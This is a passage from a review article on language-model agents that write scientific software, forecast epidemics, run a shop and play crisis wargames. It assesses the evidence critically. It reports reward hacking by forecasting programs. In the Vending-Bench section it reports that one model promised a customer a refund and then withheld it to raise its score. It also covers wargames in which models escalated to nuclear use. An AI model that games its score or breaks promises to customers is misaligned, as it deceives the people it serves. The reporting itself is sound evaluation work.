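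Another approach is to have a second agent do the checking. A model that writes programs well doesn't necessarily test them well. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a correct program in 87.1% of single attempts, the best result of 15 models. But only 49.9% of the tests it wrote both accepted a correct program and rejected the faulty ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 82.4% on writing programs and 82.6% on writing tests.

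The researchers then paired Fable 5.1 and Astra, with one writing the program and the other testing it. The tester could run the program but couldn't read its source code, which made it harder to copy the writer's mistakes. The best result was an estimated 88.8% chance that three attempts in a row would all succeed, compared with at most 78.8% for agents working alone. The agents working alone ran on six other models, so some of the gain may come from using Fable 5.1 and Astra rather than from pairing them.

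A reviewer also has to approve correct work. Taverniers and colleagues tested a language model as a critic of GEOS input files on 12 pairs they had not used during development. Each pair had one correct file and one that contradicted the request in a way the fixed checks didn't cover. The critic found all 12 contradictions but approved only 1 of the 12 correct files and sent the other 11 to a human.

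At those rates, if 12 of 120 files were wrong, the critic would approve 9 files and send 111 to an engineer. Its corrections were less reliable than its detection. Only 7 of 12 passed the existing checks, and one of those also changed an unrelated setting. The researchers left the critic out of their main results. It might still be worth using before an expensive or dangerous decision, when an engineer would look at every file anyway and could use a list of suspicious points. A stronger model than Claude Sonnet 4.6 might raise fewer false alarms.

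### What the fixed rules cost

The best results in these experiments come from rules that someone wrote for a particular kind of problem, which limits how general the agent can be. To add geological faults that might slip, Taverniers and colleagues had to write new rules for friction, stress and fluid flow along the fault. The agent then set up and ran a 45-day simulation in 11 minutes without help. No fault slipped or opened in that run, so it doesn't show that the setup would work if one did slip or open.

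In a separate test with another simulator, OpenFOAM, the language model had to prepare two versions of a dam-break simulation from written guidance alone. Adding rules raised the pass rate from 10% to 50% for one version and 60% for the other. Without rules, the model failed all five attempts at a heat-transfer problem that needed 56 consistent input files, even with a complete working example to follow. With rules, all five attempts passed, but the rules filled in missing files from templates, so the agent's reliability depended on someone already knowing what a good setup looked like.

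Written instructions such as EasyFoam's skills are easier to extend, because the agent can apply a general procedure to cases the writer didn't foresee. But the agent can misapply or ignore them. Even with the revised skills, the agent produced an acceptable result on fewer than half of the unseen tasks.

A limited tool can be dependable if it detects when a request falls outside its rules. Suppose the rules cover 80 of every 100 requests and always give a good result for those. If the harness passes the other 20 to an expert, the user gets 80 good results and 20 delays. If it lets the language model improvise and half of those 20 fail silently, the user gets 90 good results and 10 bad ones that look just like them. The GEOS harness stops for some requests, including one that combined two features the simulator can't use together. But it can't always detect that something is missing. It records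 the default values that its rules supply, but not the ones the language model fills in while writing the file.

Language models may also make the rules easier to write. Taverniers and colleagues used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex to help develop theirs, and the lead author directed and reviewed the work. A city could develop rules the same way for a flood model it uses every year, so that fixed code prepares the input during a storm. In a kind of emergency nobody has prepared for, officials may not have time to write and test such rules. They would then have to rely on the language model's own setup or wait for an expert.

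## Forecasts and plans checked against real outcomes

Most of the scores so far compare one program's output with another's. Real events are a harder test because they don't share the simulator's equations or omissions. If frightened people stay at home, hospital admissions fall even if the model leaves out that behavior. When forecasts are submitted before the event, nobody can adjust the program to fit the outcome.

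Each event happens only once, so it takes many forecasts to separate skill from luck. Forecasts of hospital admissions in the United States are unusually plentiful. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run a flu forecasting challenge since the 2013/14 season, according to *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (2026), and it now runs similar hubs for COVID-19 and for respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common lung infection. A season yields thousands of scored forecasts, but they aren't independent because a winter wave hits many states at once.

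The forecast to beat is CDC's ensemble, which combines the submitted forecasts. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* reports that about 30 academic and industry partners took part in flu forecasting in 2024/25.

### How ERA writes a forecasting program

Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA) uses a language model to write forecasting programs that compete with these teams. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Given a description of the task, the data and a scoring rule, the language model writes a Python program, which ERA runs in an isolated environment and scores. The model then rewrites one of the existing programs, and ERA adds the new version to a tree as a branch of the program it was based on. For COVID-19, each search produced 2,000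 programs.

ERA picks the next program to rewrite by finding the highest value of

rank score + (c/n) × √N / (1 + V)

The rank score is higher for programs that performed better. The rest of the formula is a bonus that is larger for programs with fewer visits. V is a program's number of visits, counting one for itself and one for each of its descendants. N is the total number of visits in the tree, n is the number of programs, and c is a constant that Aygün and colleagues set to 1. In a tree of 100 programs with 400 visits, the bonus is 0.10 for a program with no descendants and 0.02 for one with eight. Because of this bonus, the search can return to another branch when rewriting the leading program stops helping.

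On a flu forecasting task, the best of 128 programs written this way had a lower error score than the best of 1,000 independent attempts, for all five language models tested. The size of the improvement varied a lot between models. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the error score fell from 92.4 to 72.7, but with Claude Sonnet 4.6 it fell only from 85.0 to 84.6, within the normal variation between runs. ERA chose the programs using the same data that produced these scores, so the optimiser's curse makes the scores better than they would be on new data.

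For the main COVID-19 test, Aygün and colleagues avoided that problem by scoring the programs on later weeks. ERA chose a program by its performance over six weeks, then used it to forecast the following weeks, and repeated this through the 2024/25 season. The programs' only inputs were past admissions and the population of each state or territory.

### The weighted interval score

A hospital needs to know how uncertain a forecast is, so the hubs ask for a range of possibilities. Each COVID-19 forecast consists of 23 quantiles, which are values that admissions should stay below with stated probabilities. They form a median and 11 intervals around it. The weighted interval score rewards forecasts that are both accurate and honest about their uncertainty. If y is the number of admissions that occurred, m is the median and K is the number of intervals, the score is

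[ ½|y − m| + Σ( (α/2)(u − l) + d ) ] / (K + ½)

Each interval runs from l to u, and α is the probability that the forecast assigns to values outside it, so an 80% interval has an α of 0.2. The distance d is how far y falls outside the interval, or zero if it falls inside. Lower scores are better. A wide interval therefore adds a small penalty every time, while a narrow one adds a large penalty when y falls outside it.

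Suppose two forecasters each give a median of 100 admissions and a single 80% interval, which is 80 to 130 for one and 95 to 105 for the other.

| Admissions that occurred | Score with the wide interval | Score with the narrow interval |
|---|---|---|
| 102 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| 120 | 10.0 | 17.3 |
| 150 | 33.3 | 47.3 |

For 120 admissions and the wide interval, the median contributes 10 and the width contributes 5, and dividing the total by 1.5 gives 10.

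If a forecaster gives the same number for every quantile, the score is the error in admissions. An average score of 26 is therefore equivalent to single-number forecasts that miss by 26 admissions on average. Because the score is measured in admissions, large states dominate the average. A single-number forecast that is off by 10% scores 100 in a state with 1,000 admissions and 2 in a state with 20.

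### The COVID-19 result and the objection to it

ERA's average score for 2024/25 was 26, compared with 29 for the official ensemble (lower is better), and it also beat the ensemble in most states and territories. In a separate test, Aygün and colleagues had ERA rebuild eight teams' methods from short descriptions, combine pairs of them and try ideas from other AI systems. Fourteen of the resulting strategies beat the ensemble.

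That second result is weaker than it sounds, because the test covered only three weeks in April 2025. Dozens of strategies took part, and some would probably have come out ahead by luck. In the article's *Peer Review File*, a referee noted that ERA's main model had lost to the ensemble in those weeks and asked whether earlier scores had given any sign of which strategies would win.

A more serious problem with the main result is that Aygün and colleagues ran ERA after the season, on data as of 1 May 2025, while teams that submitted forecasts during the season had to use the counts available at the time. Hospitals report late and correct their figures, so the count for last week may change considerably over the next month. Aygün and colleagues acknowledge in their methods section that they ignore this difference between early and later counts.

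Suppose a state first reports 120 admissions for last week and later corrects the figure to 200, and the true number this week is 210. A forecaster who repeats last week's figure misses by 90 using the count available at the time, but by only 10 using the corrected count, even though the method is equally crude in both cases. In *Single-cell analysis and infectious disease forecasting* (September 2025), a forecaster at the University of Virginia warned about this problem, saying that models that looked strong on past data had often failed in real time.

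In *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, Bracher and Funk (2026) measured how much this mattered. They obtained ERA's forecasts and sorted them by how much the latest available count later changed. A ratio below 1 in the table means ERA did better than the ensemble.

| Later change in the latest count | Share of state-weeks | ERA's score divided by the ensemble's |
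|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1 to 5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5 to 10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10 to 25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |
| All | 100% | 0.89 |

ERA and the ensemble performed equally well when the counts were barely revised. ERA's advantage was largest where the ensemble had started from badly wrong numbers. The nine state-weeks with the largest revisions, out of 1,430, accounted for 20% of the total difference. The forecast date of 28 December 2024 accounted for 28%, and counts from the holiday season are especially prone to revision.

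Bracher and Funk's figures show that leakage explains much of the gain, but their conclusion that it explains virtually all of it is less certain. ERA was still 8% better where the latest count changed by 1 to 5%, and 7% better overall without the most heavily revised group. Sorting by the number of admissions revised instead of the percentage reduces that 7% to 5%. Even this remainder might come from leakage, since small revisions also help ERA and the sorting ignores corrections to earlier weeks. Rerunning ERA on the data as they stood each week would settle how much of the gain comes from leakage.

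The evidence therefore doesn't support the claim that ERA beat the ensemble by 11%, but it is consistent with ERA roughly matching the ensemble. That would still be impressive for software that writes its own forecasting programs. Six of the eight rebuilt methods scored better than the originals, but the same flaw probably affects that comparison, because the original teams had worked with uncorrected data.

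The retrospective test also couldn't show how well ERA would perform with unreliable counts. A program chosen for its performance on corrected data may give too much weight to the latest count.

*EpiGuard*, an outbreak-warning system from October 2026, uses a language model to assess evidence and choose among forecasting models. In its case study, the system used 12 weeks of past case counts to forecast the next four, and it detected a rise in cyclosporiasis, an intestinal infection, before the official outbreak notice. If those were final counts, they may include cases that nobody had yet reported when the forecast would have been made. A test on a known outbreak also can't show how often the system would raise a false alarm.

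### Forecasting a season in real time

The best answer to these objections is to submit forecasts before the outcome is known. Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026) did this for flu, COVID-19 and RSV in the United States during the 2025/26 season, in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search*. They report that an ensemble of the machine-written models consistently matched or outperformed CDC's ensembles.

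According to Google Research (2026), its team submitted weekly flu forecasts from November 2025 for every state, up to four weeks ahead. The team joined the COVID-19 hub late that year and also submitted to the new RSV hub. In May 2026, *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)* (Dorfman and Brenner, 2026) reported that Google's forecasts had the best average accuracy over the season for all three viruses.

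Most of these reports come from Google, and Nicholas Reich, who runs the public leaderboards for flu and COVID-19, is a consultant on the project and co-wrote the study. But the hub keeps a public record of the flu forecasts, as CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) notes, so outsiders can check the scores. Although Bracher and Funk reject the claim about the previous season, they describe the real-time performance as convincing and say that the model topped the leaderboard for all three diseases.

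The 2025/26 forecasts were submitted in real time, which rules out leakage from later revisions. Their result is the strongest evidence so far that software written by a language model can compete with experts on a real task. It doesn't support the 2024/25 result, because Google had changed the system. In 2024/25, ERA chose one program based on six recent weeks, while the newer version combined several programs.

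Combining the models' forecasts was probably sensible. Work on CDC's earlier COVID-19 forecasts, summarised in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, found that weighting models by past performance worked well when their skill was stable, but less well when it varied from week to week. Choosing only the model that did best recently is an extreme form of such weighting.

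One language model wrote every program in the ensemble, so they could all have had the same error. The results suggest that this wasn't a serious problem, and Martinson and colleagues describe the programs as methodologically diverse. They also used a language model to check that each program followed the scientific theory it was supposed to implement.

Another safeguard was to measure errors on a logarithmic scale. In tests on past data, Martinson and colleagues found that this prevented reward hacking, in which a program improves its score without doing the intended job better. On a logarithmic scale, a 10% overestimate adds the same error in a small state as in a large one, so a program improves its score less by fitting a few large states and neglecting the rest.

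A forecast can rank high on a leaderboard and still not be good enough to act on. A health office, for example, might care more about whether admissions will rise or fall than about their exact number. Kennedy, Ferguson and colleagues (2026) scored the two separately in *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England*, using a weighted interval score per head of population for the counts and a different score for the direction of the trend. A forecast that ranks well on one measure may not rank well on the other, so the office should choose the measure that fits its decision.

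The evidence also covers just one season, in a country with an established reporting system and many rival models to learn from. RSV was the hardest case because the programs had little past data to use, and Martinson and colleagues report that the system handled it successfully. But RSV is a familiar virus with a regular season, while a new virus would have no past seasons to learn from, and its first case counts might depend mainly on how many people get tested.

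ERA has also produced forecasts outside medicine. Dorfman and Brenner report that an ERA-written model of US retail sales matched or beat both a commercial consensus estimate and a forecast from the Chicago Federal Reserve. ERA's programs also beat every entry on the May 2025 leaderboard of a benchmark of 28 time-series datasets, though one of the article's referees objected that several stronger methods had appeared since. The method is general in that it can work on any problem with past data and a score that a computer can calculate.

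### Why a good forecast may not help choose a policy

A planner also needs to know how the outcome would change under a different action. ERA's forecasts don't have to show this. A program can predict next week's admissions accurately from recent trends and seasonal averages without any information about vaccines or school closures. The health office couldn't use that program to estimate the effect of closing schools, because the program has no input for closures.

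Let Y(a) be the number of admissions if the city closes schools and Y(b) the number if it keeps them open. The effect of closing them is

Y(a) − Y(b)

When a forecast compares two policies, only the outcome of the chosen policy can be observed. Suppose the forecast is 3,000 hospital admissions if schools stay open, the city closes them, and 1,800 people are admitted. The forecast may have been too high, the closure may have worked, or people may have become more careful on their own. Even an accurate forecast of 1,800 admissions with schools closed wouldn't show which explanation is right, because models that fit the same data can disagree about how many people would have been admitted with schools open.

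Counterfactual scenarios are much easier to produce than to check. Records of past infections can test EpiAgent's fitted parameters, but they can show the outcome of at most one of the three booster policies it compared, because the policies are alternatives for the same place and season.

The agents in *EpidemIQs* (2025) automate even more of the work. They read the literature, derive equations, model who has contact with whom, run simulations with random events and write a paper about the results. With GPT-4.1 and a smaller version of it, each study costs about $1.57. The evaluation measured whether the system finished its tasks, and a language model and human experts reviewed the work. Reviewers can find an incorrect equation or an unjustified assumption, but they can't observe how an epidemic would have gone under a different policy.

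Researchers can compare policies fairly in a simulated epidemic because they can rerun the same epidemic under each one. In *Enabling Robust Epidemic Control via LLM-Elicited Causal Discovery*, Go, Qian and Yoon tested a planner that could adjust five measures of the kind a government might use before a vaccine exists. The planner had no data from the current outbreak. A language model suggested which factors influence which others and supplied starting estimates. When the planner used these estimates, cumulative infections were 25.8% lower than with uninformative ones. The simulation can't show whether a real population would respond in the same way.

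Sometimes a planner can test a predicted effect on real people. A city without enough staff to send booster reminders everywhere could choose at random which districts get them first. If the simulation predicts that reminders raise vaccination by ten percentage points and the difference between the groups is two, the city knows to correct the model before using it to plan the remaining reminders. This works for small measures that can vary by district, but is much harder for a border closure. Even with reminders, infections can spread between districts and make the groups harder to compare.

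ERA-style forecasts would be most useful to a health office for decisions that respond to the epidemic without changing it much, such as how many nurses to schedule two weeks ahead. The forecast then stays valid after the office acts on it, and the office can check its accuracy against next month's figures.

### An agent that runs a shop

A shop is an inexpensive place to let an agent carry out its own plans, and the shop's accounts show the result. For Project Vend in spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, called Claudius, chose products, set prices, contacted suppliers and answered customers, while people at Andon Labs restocked the shelves.

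The shop lost money. According to Anthropic's June 2025 account, Claudius sold metal cubes for less than they cost, told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist, and let people talk it into discounts. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15 online. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the staff discount, Claudius announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

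These mistakes had little to do with calculation. A simulation of the shop could have shown that the discounts were unprofitable, but Claudius had already acknowledged this and still didn't stick to its plan.

In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the shop used newer models and better tools, and its finances improved. Anthropic found it particularly helpful to make the agent look up prices and delivery times before quoting them to a customer. Adding a second agent as chief executive helped less, because it approved generous requests far more often than it refused them. This fits the experiments on silent failures, where requiring a measurement worked better than asking an agent for its opinion.

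The real shop could be run only once, so nobody knows how much of each result was luck or how a human manager would have done. Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' simulated version, can be run repeatedly. In the original test, from February 2025, each agent started with $500 and had to run a vending machine for months of simulated time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200 in cash and stock, compared with about $840 for the one human who tried it. But the agent's results varied widely, and its worst run ended with less than $500. A typical failure began when an agent assumed that an order had arrived before it had. Some agents then concluded that the business had collapsed and stopped running it, instead of checking the next day. The failures didn't tend to start when the model's working memory filled up, so more memory alone might not have prevented them.

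Newer models have earned much more. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000 in a revised version of the benchmark that lasts a simulated year. Andon Labs also reported that the model promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it, which raised its score. A real shop would eventually lose customers that way, but this hardly affects the simulated bank balance. Anyone using such a benchmark to choose an agent for a real business would need to read the agent's messages as well as check its final balance.

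## Experiments in which language models play the people in a crisis

Many plans must account for people who decide for themselves how to respond, such as a shop's customers, the residents of a locked-down city or the government across a disputed border. A solver cannot calculate their decisions from equations, so planners have long asked people to play the other side. A language model can now play that role instead, and can do so hundreds of times a night.

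### Roles, moves and a referee

Armies have played wargames for over two centuries. Kayser-Bril's *Where the army does not use AI* describes the usual form, in which officers control units in a scenario and a referee with military knowledge decides the outcome of each action. The referee's job is called adjudication.

In a language-model wargame, the designers write a role for each model, such as the leader of a country with a certain history and army, and may also give it a goal. Some games offer a menu of permitted moves, while others accept any move the model can describe. Each turn, the software sends every model the current situation and a record of the game so far, then collects their moves. A person, a formula or another language model decides the results of the moves, and the next turn begins.

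In the notation of the first section, with b(t) for the other side's move, the situation evolves as

s(t+1) = Φ(s(t), a(t), b(t), θ)

The language model supplies the people's behavior, b, and adjudication, Φ, determines what happens as a result. An error in either can invalidate the test. Even if the model imitates a foreign leader perfectly, the result can be wrong if the referee lets a blockade succeed that would fail in reality.

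### The first escalation results

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) first reported that language models tend to escalate. The same language model played all eight fictional nations, which interacted for 14 simulated days. Each day, a nation could send messages and choose up to three of 27 actions, from trade agreements to a nuclear strike. Every action changed quantities such as military capacity by a fixed amount, and GPT-3.5 summarized the consequences.

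The researchers sorted the actions into six levels of severity and gave an action at level x a score of

2^x − 4

This gives −2 for de-escalation, 0 for keeping the status quo, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for nuclear action, so it takes 30 de-escalating actions to offset one nuclear action. The table shows results for a neutral scenario, in which nobody had attacked anyone before the game began, averaged over ten games per model.

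| Model | Average escalation score | Violent, non-nuclear actions | Nuclear actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 20.9 | 2.0% | 0.21% |
| GPT-4-Base | 19.1 | 5.7% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4 | 9.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 2.0 | 4.8 | 0.03% | 0% |
| Llama-2-Chat | 4.4 | 2.6% | 0.20% |

All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a significant decline in its escalation score over the 14 days. A high score doesn't necessarily mean war, because posturing and military build-ups also add points. GPT-4 took no violent actions but scored more than twice as high as Llama-2-Chat, which used force in about one action in forty and occasionally used nuclear weapons.

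Even in the neutral scenario, the designers had given some nations the goal of changing the world order and others the goal of preserving it. Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't sufficiently study agents without conflicting goals, and they present the work as a proof of concept.

### Nuclear use in 95% of games

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested newer models in a longer and more detailed game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21.

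Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions had hidden values ranging from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. Pulling back to the starting line had a value of 0, and a limited nuclear strike had a value of 450.

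Payne reports tactical nuclear use, meaning an action worth 450 or more, in 20 of the 21 games (95%). The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, which lasted 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. No model chose any of the eight concessions. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases a rule that simulates accidents raised GPT-5.2's already extreme actions to the maximum.

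The 95% may slightly overstate how often anyone fired a nuclear weapon, because two of the actions above 450 are threats. A game that went no further than one of these threats would still pass the 450 mark. Payne mentions three occasions on which a side threatened a strategic strike before either side had used a nuclear weapon.

The larger problem is that the rules reward escalation. After each turn, the side whose action had the higher value gains territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead wins the game. A threat against cities has a value of only 350 until one side has used a nuclear weapon, so the first nuclear strike also makes later threats worth more. Nuclear exchanges wear down both armies, but civilian deaths don't affect who wins. The models couldn't see the action values, though they could see how territory changed after each turn.

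GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four that it played against other models. Under these rules, the side that escalates less loses ground almost by definition, so the losses don't show that restraint invites attack, though a planner might read them that way.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. It reached 450 in all eight of them, compared with 17% of its open-ended games, and won six. Payne notes that the deadline games had their own scenarios, so the effect of the deadlines can't be fully separated from that of the rest of the briefing. One of those briefings told the players that "Failure to act preemptively means certain destruction", so a model that struck first after reading it would be doing roughly what the briefing recommended.

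Payne argues that the Cold War setting didn't determine the results, because the three models played so differently when given the same descriptions. The differences are good evidence that models have different tendencies, but they don't show how much of the escalation comes from the models, since every game used the same scoring rule.

The models also mispredicted each other's actions. Their forecasts were off by 85 to 149 points on average, and 6 to 11% were at least 200 points too low. A planner who uses a language model to predict a human leader would face these errors and probably others, because these models were predicting other language models, not people.

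### Where the escalation comes from

League and Dawson (2026), analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, expected to see the same pattern but didn't. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. In the first set-up, the players chose their own aims and could make any move they could describe. They avoided war but carried out nuclear demonstrations. In the second, the analysts gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players found a way out without a demonstration. In the third, the analysts told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear.

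This suggests that escalation depends on the goals a game assigns. But each set-up had only a few runs. If "a few" means three, three games without a nuclear strike can't rule out a true strike rate as high as 63%, which would produce that result about 5% of the time (0.37³). The game also differed from Payne's in at least two ways, by assigning no goals and by letting the models choose their moves freely. League and Dawson say they can't tell which difference mattered.

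Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, had offered a different explanation a few months earlier. Writers on nuclear strategy have written much more about threats and resolve than about how to accept a defeat or end a nuclear war after limited use. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on it, while officials express their doubts in private, where they never enter the training data. A model trained on the public record would therefore learn an unrealistically aggressive version of strategy. Rivera and colleagues suggested something similar in 2024 but didn't test it.

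Training text alone can't easily explain why League and Dawson's players found a way out of the crisis twice and then went to nuclear war, because changing Red's instructions didn't change that text. Both explanations could be right, though. A goal may lead the model to try to win whatever the consequences, and the strategy literature it was trained on may supply the methods.

GPT-4-Base provides a little evidence that the text a model learns from affects its choices in these games. It had learned from text but hadn't had the later training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harm. It chose nuclear action far more often than the other models, and once justified a strike with "We have it! Let's use it." However, a model without that later training also follows a game's instructions less precisely, so some of its strikes may have been close to random.

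League and Dawson propose testing the game's structure directly by running a few hundred games with one model and one scenario, varying both the type of move and the source of the goals. With 400 games, each comparison would have 200 games on either side, enough to measure a difference in nuclear use to within about ten percentage points. Varying the scoring rule would also be worthwhile, since it could matter more than either. Testing the training-text explanation would be harder and would probably require models trained on different texts.

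If the assigned goals cause the escalation, a planner who uses such players can fix much of it by writing a more realistic brief for the opponent, but that may not be enough if the cause is the training text.

### The same game with human experts

Panda and Reddie also object, more basically, that wargames exist to study human judgement, so a game between language models provides data about language models and very little about how people would handle a nuclear crisis. League and Dawson reply that future decisions may come from people and AI systems working together, which makes the AI's play worth studying too. That is a fair reason to study an AI adviser, but it doesn't make a language model a good substitute for a human opponent, which depends on how similarly the two play.

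In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared national security experts with language models in a crisis game. The 214 experts, in 48 teams, advised a US president during a fictional confrontation with China near Taiwan. The game had two moves and 21 possible actions. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then played the same game, with one model writing the discussion and decisions of a whole team.

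GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more capable models were not closer to the experts on this measure. The measure can overstate agreement, because it counts an action as a match whenever the difference isn't statistically significant, and 48 teams are too few to detect a modest difference.

The models' choices differed from the experts' on some of the most consequential actions. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely than the experts to let an AI-enabled weapon choose targets automatically, although all three models were also more likely to hold fire unless fired upon. Adding the president's priorities to the briefing (protecting American lives, limiting damage to the ships and avoiding escalation) made GPT-3.5 fire at Chinese vessels more often.

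Lamparth and colleagues also looked at how a team's first move related to its second. The table shows how often teams acted aggressively in the second move.

| Players | After an aggressive first move | After a de-escalatory first move |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-3.5 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 86% |

Using GPT-4o to estimate how often a cautious team stays cautious gives 14%, compared with 35% for the experts. The human figure is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way, but GPT-4o's estimate is probably still too low. A planner who relied on it would undervalue a calm opening.

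Longer simulated discussions led to more aggressive choices and more actions in total. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, this brought the aggressiveness closer to that of the human teams but moved the number of actions further from theirs, so no discussion length made the simulation realistic in both respects.

In the simulated discussions, players made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when instructed to. When the researchers described every member of a team as a strict pacifist, the team's choices didn't differ significantly from those of a team of aggressive sociopaths. These models are now old, and newer ones may play a character more convincingly. A planner can check this with little effort by giving the simulated opponent two opposite personalities and seeing whether its choices change.

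### Simulated residents in an epidemic

Epidemic planners need to know how many people will stay at home, and predictions of this are easier to compare with real behaviour than predictions of what people would do in a nuclear crisis. In *The Epi-LLM Framework*, Ferencz, Keeling and colleagues (2026) used data from a 15-day smartphone game at the American University of Iraq-Baghdad, in which a simulated disease spread between participants whose phones came close together. They gave simulated people the participants' survey answers about health and had four language models make the simulated people's decisions.

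Each day a simulated person could earn 5 points by quarantining, or 10 or 15 points by staying active and risking infection. Those who died lost all their points. With all four models, the share in quarantine peaked at 58 to 65% on the sixth day, and the epidemic peaked lower than it did with no quarantine. Simulated people who thought the disease was severe quarantined more, as players did in the human game.

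Ferencz and colleagues also compared how well beliefs predicted quarantine, using a pseudo-R², which is near 0 when the predictors explain almost nothing. It was 0.055 for the simulated people and 0.072 for the real ones. The similarity is encouraging, but health beliefs explained little in either group, and similar values don't show that the two groups quarantined equally often or on the same days. Some connection between beliefs and choices was also to be expected, because the prompts contained the survey answers.

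A health office would need greater accuracy than this. Take the first section's epidemic, with a reproduction number of 3 and one hospital bed for every hundred infected people. Suppose a share q of residents, chosen at random each day, quarantines and neither catches nor spreads the disease. Transmission requires two active people, so the reproduction number becomes

3(1 − q)²

If 30% of people quarantine, the reproduction number is 1.47 and the city needs about 580 beds per million people at the peak. If 40% do, the reproduction number is 1.08 and the city needs fewer than 30 beds per million. An error of ten percentage points in the simulated quarantine rate would therefore change the estimate of beds needed about twentyfold.

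The choice of language model also made a visible difference. In simulations using Llama 3 70B, more people stayed in quarantine for longer and there were the fewest infections. Telling the models that the residents lived in China, Iraq, Kenya or the United Kingdom didn't produce meaningful cultural differences, so naming a city in the prompt isn't enough to make its simulated population realistic.

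Giving agents more information about individuals seems to help them imitate those people. Ferencz and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents given transcripts of interviews with real people closely reproduced those people's survey answers. A planner could interview a sample of residents in advance. But agents that accurately reproduce survey answers may not accurately predict whether people would give up two weeks' wages to stay at home.

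### Differences between people

Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, argues that even if a language model imitated individual players well, it wouldn't capture how strange people are. Human players bring grudges, preferences for certain colleagues and gaps in their memory, and in her view these make a wargame more like a real conflict.

The objection matters most when a plan fails because of a few unusual people. Suppose one leader in ten would answer a naval blockade with a missile strike. If the language model plays a typical leader every time, even a thousand games won't produce the strike. If it instead plays a different, randomly chosen leader in each game, the chance of at least one strike in ten games is about 65%.

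Making the model's choices more random adds variety but doesn't solve this. If every resident has a 70% chance of quarantining each day, everyone sometimes goes out. The average is the same if 70% always quarantine and 30% never do, but then the disease spreads within the same group day after day, and officials might do better to concentrate on that group.

Some models may also repeat history instead of responding to the game. League and Dawson ran a set of Napoleonic wargames in which France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever else had happened. A model that does this is no help with a crisis that departs from the historical record.

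Defenders of these games reply that wargames are meant to explore possibilities, not predict events. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* cites a British military manual that describes wargames as a safe place to explore what works and what doesn't. According to RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, leaders are unlikely to be able to foresee the future but may get a much fuller picture of what could happen. On this view, a simulated move only needs to be plausible enough to be worth responding to.

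Games with human players have been useful in this way. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) describes Proud Prophet, a 1983 US wargame that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. The game shocked its participants and helped shift American policy away from the idea that nuclear escalation could be controlled, without anyone having to show that a real war would have followed the same course.

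The reply is convincing when the goal is to find weaknesses in a plan. If a simulated opponent cuts a supply route that the planners had forgotten, they can check the route on a map, and it doesn't matter how human the opponent was. But exploration also requires variety. Payne's models never offered a concession in 21 games, so a diplomat who used them to explore a crisis would get no practice in responding to concessions.

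### What it means for a plan to survive

Planners learn more when a plan fails against simulated players than when it survives, and a failure also gives them something specific to investigate. Suppose a planner thinks a plan is equally likely to be good or bad, and that 30% of bad plans and 10% of good ones fail in the game. A failure then raises the chance that the plan is bad from 50% to 75%, while survival raises the chance that it is good from 50% to only 56%.

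Running the same game many more times averages out chance but, as with other simulators, does not remove any bias in the model, brief or referee. Changing the model, the opponent's goals and the adjudication rule would give more independent tests, although models trained on similar texts may still omit the same possible response.

A ceasefire plan that has succeeded in a thousand such games has therefore been tested thoroughly against one model's habits under one set of rules, but only lightly against the government that would have to accept it. The foreign ministry could use the games to fix the plan's obvious weaknesses, then ask several people who know that government well, and who disagree about it, to look for ways the plan could fail.

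## Planning systems already in use

Planners in the US armed forces have begun using language models connected to combat simulators, and a university has used a simulated crowd to revise its evacuation procedures. Most public information about the military systems comes from the laboratories, services and companies that build or use them. These organizations are good sources on how a system works and who has tried it, but they also want it to succeed, so their performance figures need independent support.

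### From a sentence to a combat simulation

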